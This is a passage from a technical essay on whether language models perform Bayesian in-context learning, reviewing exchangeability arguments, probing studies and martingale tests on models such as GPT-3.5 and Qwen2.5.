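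For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks on the same simulated tasks using only noisy labels, and used total variance in the search. The networks with separate outputs usually found better values. The gains were clearest on eight problems of choosing training settings, and smaller on five synthetic functions. This supports the claim that total variance misleads the search, although some of the gain may come from the extra training targets. The split also reflects the simulator's normally distributed noise, so it may be less reliable on problems with other kinds of noise.

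## Applying the argument to pretrained language models

Researchers who train a PFN choose its prior and know which rows are exchangeable, because they wrote the simulator. Language models learn from ordered text written for many purposes, and nobody knows what prior that text implies. People still describe a language model as Bayesian when it learns a task from a few examples in a prompt.

### Which steps carry over

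The exchangeability assumption fails for tokens but can hold for larger units. If a prompt lists ten unrelated film reviews with their ratings, the order of the reviews carries no information, and the list could in principle continue forever. De Finetti's theorem then lets us model the examples as sharing a hidden relation between reviews and ratings, and the ideal prediction of an eleventh review's rating averages over the possible relations.

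It is much less clear whether training brings the model close to that Bayesian ideal. Pretraining on log loss trains the model to estimate the probability of whatever comes next in the training text. Some lists in that text are not exchangeable because they are sorted, follow a trend, or end with a joke that breaks the pattern. Lists of independent examples are also rare, so a model can have a low average loss and still predict badly after one. Position encodings and causal masks let the model use the order of the examples, and it may learn to do so if that lowers its loss on other text.

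Later training changes the target again. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess at a coin flip, and the posterior predictive probability of heads is 2/3. Guessing heads two thirds of the time earns 5/9 on average, while always guessing heads earns 2/3. Training on this reward alone therefore pushes the model's probability of guessing heads towards 1. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits this effect but does not restore the original target.

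### Order effects in an exact Bayesian

Even if a model matched its training text perfectly, its predictions could depend on the order of the symbols. Suppose 90% of the lists of zeros and ones in that text come from flipping a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly for each list. The other 10% start with a fair flip, and each later symbol repeats the previous one with probability 3/4. After five zeros followed by five ones, exact Bayesian inference gives the repeating source a probability of 0.79 and predicts another 1 with probability 0.70. If the five ones come first, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.30.

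This predictor also breaks the martingale property. After the zeros and then the ones, it gives the next symbol a 0.70 chance of being a 1, but the symbol after that only 0.60. Order effects and drift therefore rule out Bayesian prediction under a model in which the examples are exchangeable, the kind de Finetti's theorem supplies, but they don't prove that a predictor departs from Bayes' rule.

### Inferring a concept from ordered text

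*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* explains how learning from examples could arise without exchangeable tokens. In its setup, each training document has a hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This model moves between unseen states, and each state produces a token. For example, under a concept for biographies, a name might be followed by a nationality and then an occupation.

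A prompt consists of independent examples that share one concept, such as names paired with nationalities, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Such a prompt would be unusual as a document, because biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The paper assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of documents exactly, and analyzes what that distribution predicts after such a prompt.

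Let θ* be the prompt's concept and θ a wrong one. After n examples, the posterior odds of θ against θ* are the prior odds times $e^{n r_n}$, where $r_n$ is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio divided by n. If $r_n$ settles below zero, the wrong concept's share of the posterior vanishes. The paper proves that this happens for every wrong concept if each example of k tokens carries enough evidence:

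$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\log\frac{1}{s}+2\log\frac{c_2}{c_1}+\log\frac{c_4}{c_3}.$$

On the left, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average divergence between the predictions for token j under the prompt's concept and under a wrong one. The right-hand side accounts for the unnatural transitions between examples. Under the prompt's concept, every starting state has probability at least s. The probability of moving to a delimiter state is at least $c_1$ under the prompt's concept and at most $c_2$ under a wrong one, and the probability of starting in a delimiter state is between $c_3$ and $c_4$.

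With s = 1/50, $c_2=2c_1$ and $c_3=c_4$, the right-hand side is 5.3 nats. If every token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence, each example needs at least 11 tokens. Longer examples help because extra tokens add evidence without adding more joins.

The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be among the training concepts, and every transition between hidden states to be possible under that concept. If its conditions hold, the model's most probable answer comes to match the true most probable answer as examples accumulate. The theorem does not show that the model gives this answer the right probability.

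In this setting the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so even the exact predictor can depend on the order of the examples. Falck and colleagues point out that the paper's assumptions make the likelihood of a prompt close to what it would be if the examples were independent. The account therefore approximates de Finetti's form without assuming exchangeability.

The paper also trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on a small artificial data set of this kind. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The theory doesn't cover some of the results. Larger models learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was the same, which the theory can't explain because it assumes a perfect fit. Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, and in some settings a prompt with no examples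 worked better than one with a few.

### Looking for the hidden parameter inside the network

If a language model infers something like θ, we may be able to find it in the network. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for a document's mixture of topics, which depends little on word order. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that draws a mixture of topics for each document, then draws each word by picking a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. Under LDA, the words are exchangeable and the mixture corresponds to θ.

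They first trained small networks on 10,000 artificial 100-word documents generated this way, using five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They then froze each network and fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the topic mixture from the network's internal representation. The table shows how often the probe's top topic was the true one, which is harder to predict when a document's topics are more evenly mixed.

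| Method | Least mixed | Most mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to predict the next word | 82.8% | 70.5% |
| BERT, trained to fill in hidden words | 83.6% | 46.6% |
| Word vectors trained together with the probe | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Real documents have no known topic mixture, so the probes had to predict the mixture that LDA inferred with 20 topics. On Wikipedia articles, probes reached 88.5% accuracy for the large version of GPT-2 and 87.3% for Llama 2. On newsgroup posts, accuracy was about 62% for both models. For a GPT-2 with random weights, it was 58.1% on Wikipedia and 27.3% on newsgroups, compared with 5% for guessing. Training makes topics easier to decode, but a probe can recover a good deal of topic information from an untrained network.

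Single words are strong clues to a topic, so a probe can combine the clues in the word vectors itself. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on documents from a different topic model. Each transformer's probe worked well only on documents from its own topic model, which suggests that the representation reflects statistics learned in training. This doesn't show that the transformer uses the topic mixture to predict the next word, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The probe also returns a single mixture, so it can't show whether the network represents uncertainty about that mixture.

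Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing the representation and checking whether the prediction changes. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, did this with coin flips and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They took pairs of prompts with different counts of the two symbols and copied a small part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into the other. This moved the model's preference between the symbols about 88% of the way to its value for the first prompt, whereas random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something like the count, but this doesn't show that it has a posterior, because a program that predicts the observed frequency also uses the count without having one.

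### Simulated flips, measurements and patients

Falck and colleagues tested the models' predictions instead of their internal representations. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the data were independent and identically distributed, then listed n observations. The model then generated m more, one at a time, with each added to the prompt before the next.

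The researchers used three kinds of data: flips of coins with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7; normal measurements with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1; and short text records of patients, in which the chance of a disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without. For numbers, they usually ran 200 simulations per setting and calculated two statistics.

- $T_1$ is the average of the first half of the simulated values minus the average of the second half. They also calculated it for squared values, to detect changes in spread.
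- $T_2$ measures whether a simulated value is as strongly related to the next one as to one k places later. It averages $(z_{i+1}-z_{i+k})\,z_i$, where $z_i$ is the i-th simulated value.

Both statistics have an expected value of zero if the martingale property holds. To allow for chance variation, Falck and colleagues ran the same simulations with an exact Bayesian model and checked whether the language model's statistics fell within the Bayesian model's range.

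| Data | Simulated values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Half as many as observed | Most models pass; GPT-4 fails for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | Twice as many | More models fail |
| Coin flips | Ten times as many | Llama 2 and Mistral drift strongly towards 1 |
| Measurements, mean −1 | Half as many | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Patient records | Half as many | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fail |

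The summary that language models pass on short paths and fail on long ones therefore fits the coin flips but not the patient records. For measurements, models often appeared to pass on short paths when the mean was 0, but most failed even there when it was −1 or 1. The test is also less sensitive on short paths. With 200 simulations of a nearly fair coin, chance alone moves $T_1$ by up to about 0.028 on paths of 25 flips and 0.014 on paths of 100, so a model with a drift of 0.02 would usually pass on the shorter paths and fail on the longer ones.

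Longer paths are also more likely to contain a rare mistake. Falck and colleagues suggest that a model may occasionally stop treating the list as independent draws. If this happens with probability 1% at each step, it affects 22% of 25-step paths and 63% of 100-step paths. They removed outlying paths before calculating the statistics, so a few extreme simulations do not explain the failures.

GPT-3.5 passed the drift test for measurements with mean −1, but its simulated values had a variance of 0.71, which is too low. A Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 can never predict a variance below 1, since uncertainty about the mean only adds to it.

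A third statistic, $T_3$, measured how widely the estimated bias of a coin varied between simulations, as a stand-in for posterior uncertainty. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread should shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the prompt gets longer. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the overconfidence, but not the wide spread with many observations, so an unusual prior is unlikely to explain the departure from Bayesian behavior. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

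GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models tested with *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. This fits the earlier point about a changed target, but the models also differed in other ways. By contrast, fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin-flip sequences with random biases improved its results, although it still failed some checks.

These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how current models behave. A later paper, *Martingale Score*, applies the martingale property to reasoning by testing whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change. This is a useful check on reasoning, but it doesn't involve an exchangeable sequence of observations.

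### What order costs in log loss

Falck and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the examples in a prompt took a model from leading accuracy in text classification to random guessing. Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much the departure from exchangeability adds to the log loss.

Let b be the Bayesian prediction for the next item, which ignores order. Let $q_g$ be the model's prediction when the examples appear in order g, and $\bar q$ the average of these predictions over orders. Their theorem splits the average divergence in two:

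$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q_g(y)\big]\ge 0.$$

J is the extra divergence, on average, from using the prediction for one order instead of the average prediction across orders. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 2/3, and the model predicts 0.57 for one order and 0.77 for another. The average divergence is 0.024 nats, and nearly all of it is J, since the averaged prediction of 0.67 is almost correct.

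The theorem assumes that reordering the examples leaves the task unchanged. It assumes nothing about how the model works, so it holds for any predictor, good or bad. The case for calling language models nearly Bayesian therefore depends on the experiments.

After 256 coin flips, the excess loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Both figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution. An exact Bayesian loses only about 0.003 bits on that flip from not knowing the coin's bias, so the smaller model's excess is about seven times as large. Chlon and colleagues also prove a bound on how much predictions can vary with the order of the flips. For an excess of 0.020 bits, the bound allows predictions from two random orders to typically differ by up to 17 percentage points.

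On long lists, Bayesian predictions nearly match the observed frequency, so Chlon and colleagues also tested short lists to tell the two apart. After four flips, the model's order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequency, by 0.134 bits. But the observed frequency is easy to beat because it gives zero probability to anything not yet seen. A regression test is more informative. With only four input-output pairs, the model's predictions were closer to the full Bayesian prediction than to a fitted line with fixed noise in 95% of cases. Unlike the fixed-noise prediction, the Bayesian one widens when the line is uncertain, and the model's predictions partly did the same.

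Two experiments investigated the source of the order effects. Restarting the position numbers at each example, so that the model no longer received the example's place in the list, cut the variance between orders about 21-fold. It also raised the loss on the prediction task from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, so the more consistent predictions were worse. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

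In the other experiment, small transformers trained without position encodings gave the same prediction for every order of the items, apart from rounding. Chlon and colleagues describe this as exact exchangeability, but it shows only order-invariance. Their networks also pooled the items in a way that ignores order by design, so the result doesn't apply to a causal transformer with several layers.

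Order mattered less on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Averaging over 16 orders of the eight examples lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy at about 70%. Of the 359 answers that were wrong after averaging, 319 were wrong in every order. Order dependence raised the loss more when the prompt contained pieces of evidence for answering a factual question, by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1.

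### Averaging does not restore the martingale property

Averaging over all orders makes predictions order-invariant, but this does not guarantee exchangeability. The hedging rule pulls the uniform-prior prediction towards 1/2. Its predictions already do not depend on order, so averaging leaves them, and their drift, unchanged.

Averaging a rule's predictions over the possible orders of past results can even create drift. For example, a rule that moves its predicted probability of heads halfway towards each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) has the martingale property. If it starts at 0.5, it predicts 0.75 after one head. A second head would raise this to 0.875 and a tail would lower it to 0.375, so the expected next prediction is 0.75. Averaging over orders changes the prediction after one head and one tail to 0.5, the average of 0.375 and 0.625. The expected next prediction after one head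 is then 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78, which is higher than 0.75, so the averaged rule does not have the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They shuffled the observed data before each simulation, so their results average over orders of the prompt, and they still found the drift. Chlon and colleagues' work does not show that such simulations are reliable, because it scores one prediction at a time on data that the model did not generate.

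The original version of their paper made a stronger claim, that a measure of the martingale violation shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. The blog post *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)* disputes the argument for this claim. It adds that "Bayesian in expectation" could become a theorem if someone proved that the predictor with the lowest expected code length, averaged over models and orderings, is the Bayesian one. The current version drops the (log n)/n claim and relies on the decomposition above.

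### Making prompts more nearly exchangeable

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* averages over shuffled prompts and uses a filter to keep predictions after different histories consistent. The filter is part of its method for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The method adds one imaginary example to the prompt, with a label sampled from the model or with each possible label in turn, and measures how uncertain the model remains about the real question. For an exact Bayesian, this uncertainty, averaged over the imaginary labels, is never less than the aleatoric uncertainty. The method tries many imaginary inputs and discards those that change the average prediction too much, since an imaginary example should carry no new information. It then keeps the lowest value among the rest.

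The filter is a lenient one-step martingale test. Its threshold is the r-th smallest change among the candidates, so some candidates always pass, even if all of them violate the property badly. Repeating the real question as the imaginary input often gave the lowest estimate of aleatoric uncertainty but tended to violate the property most. When four ways of choosing the input were ranked from smallest violation (1) to largest (4), repetition averaged 3.4 with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 with Llama 3.1, while random inputs averaged about 2.0 and 1.9.

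The paper reports that shuffling brought predictions closer to the martingale property on a simple classification problem. Its other experiments test whether the resulting split of uncertainty is useful. In a bandit problem with five arms, Qwen2.5-14B supplied the predictions, and the player chose the arm with the highest predicted reward plus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty. When the player used total uncertainty, 10% to 80% of runs, depending on the setting, never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. Using epistemic uncertainty instead eliminated such runs and lowered average regret in four of the six settings.

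Results were weaker for detecting questions from an unfamiliar data set. Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but in three of the six it did worse than random guessing. In the same paper, the posterior recovered from the model's simulated data depended heavily on which statistical model was fitted to the simulations, so rollouts from a language model are not yet a dependable alternative.

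### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

The dispute is partly about which hypothesis is being debated. Any predictive rule is trivially Bayesian, because it is the exact predictor for a model whose only possible source is the rule's own distribution. The claim that a language model is Bayesian has content only if someone specifies the sources or the prior in advance.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* defines the correct conditional probabilities by the distribution of training documents. Under this definition, order effects are compatible with Bayesian inference. The theory explains how a model trained only to continue documents can work out a task from examples, but it is hard to test on a commercial language model because nobody can calculate the correct conditional probabilities for its training text.

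Falck and colleagues specify that the draws are independent given a parameter, which makes the claim testable. They explicitly state in the prompts that the data are independent, which weakens the defence that the models' predictions allowed for trends and other patterns common in real text, as in the example with five zeros and five ones. That defence also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 predicted too little variance.

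The failures matter most to people who use simulated data. In Falck and colleagues' example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial. If the simulated patients in the treatment group recover 10 percentage points too often, the estimated recovery rate for the whole group will be five points too high, and running more simulations will not correct the error.
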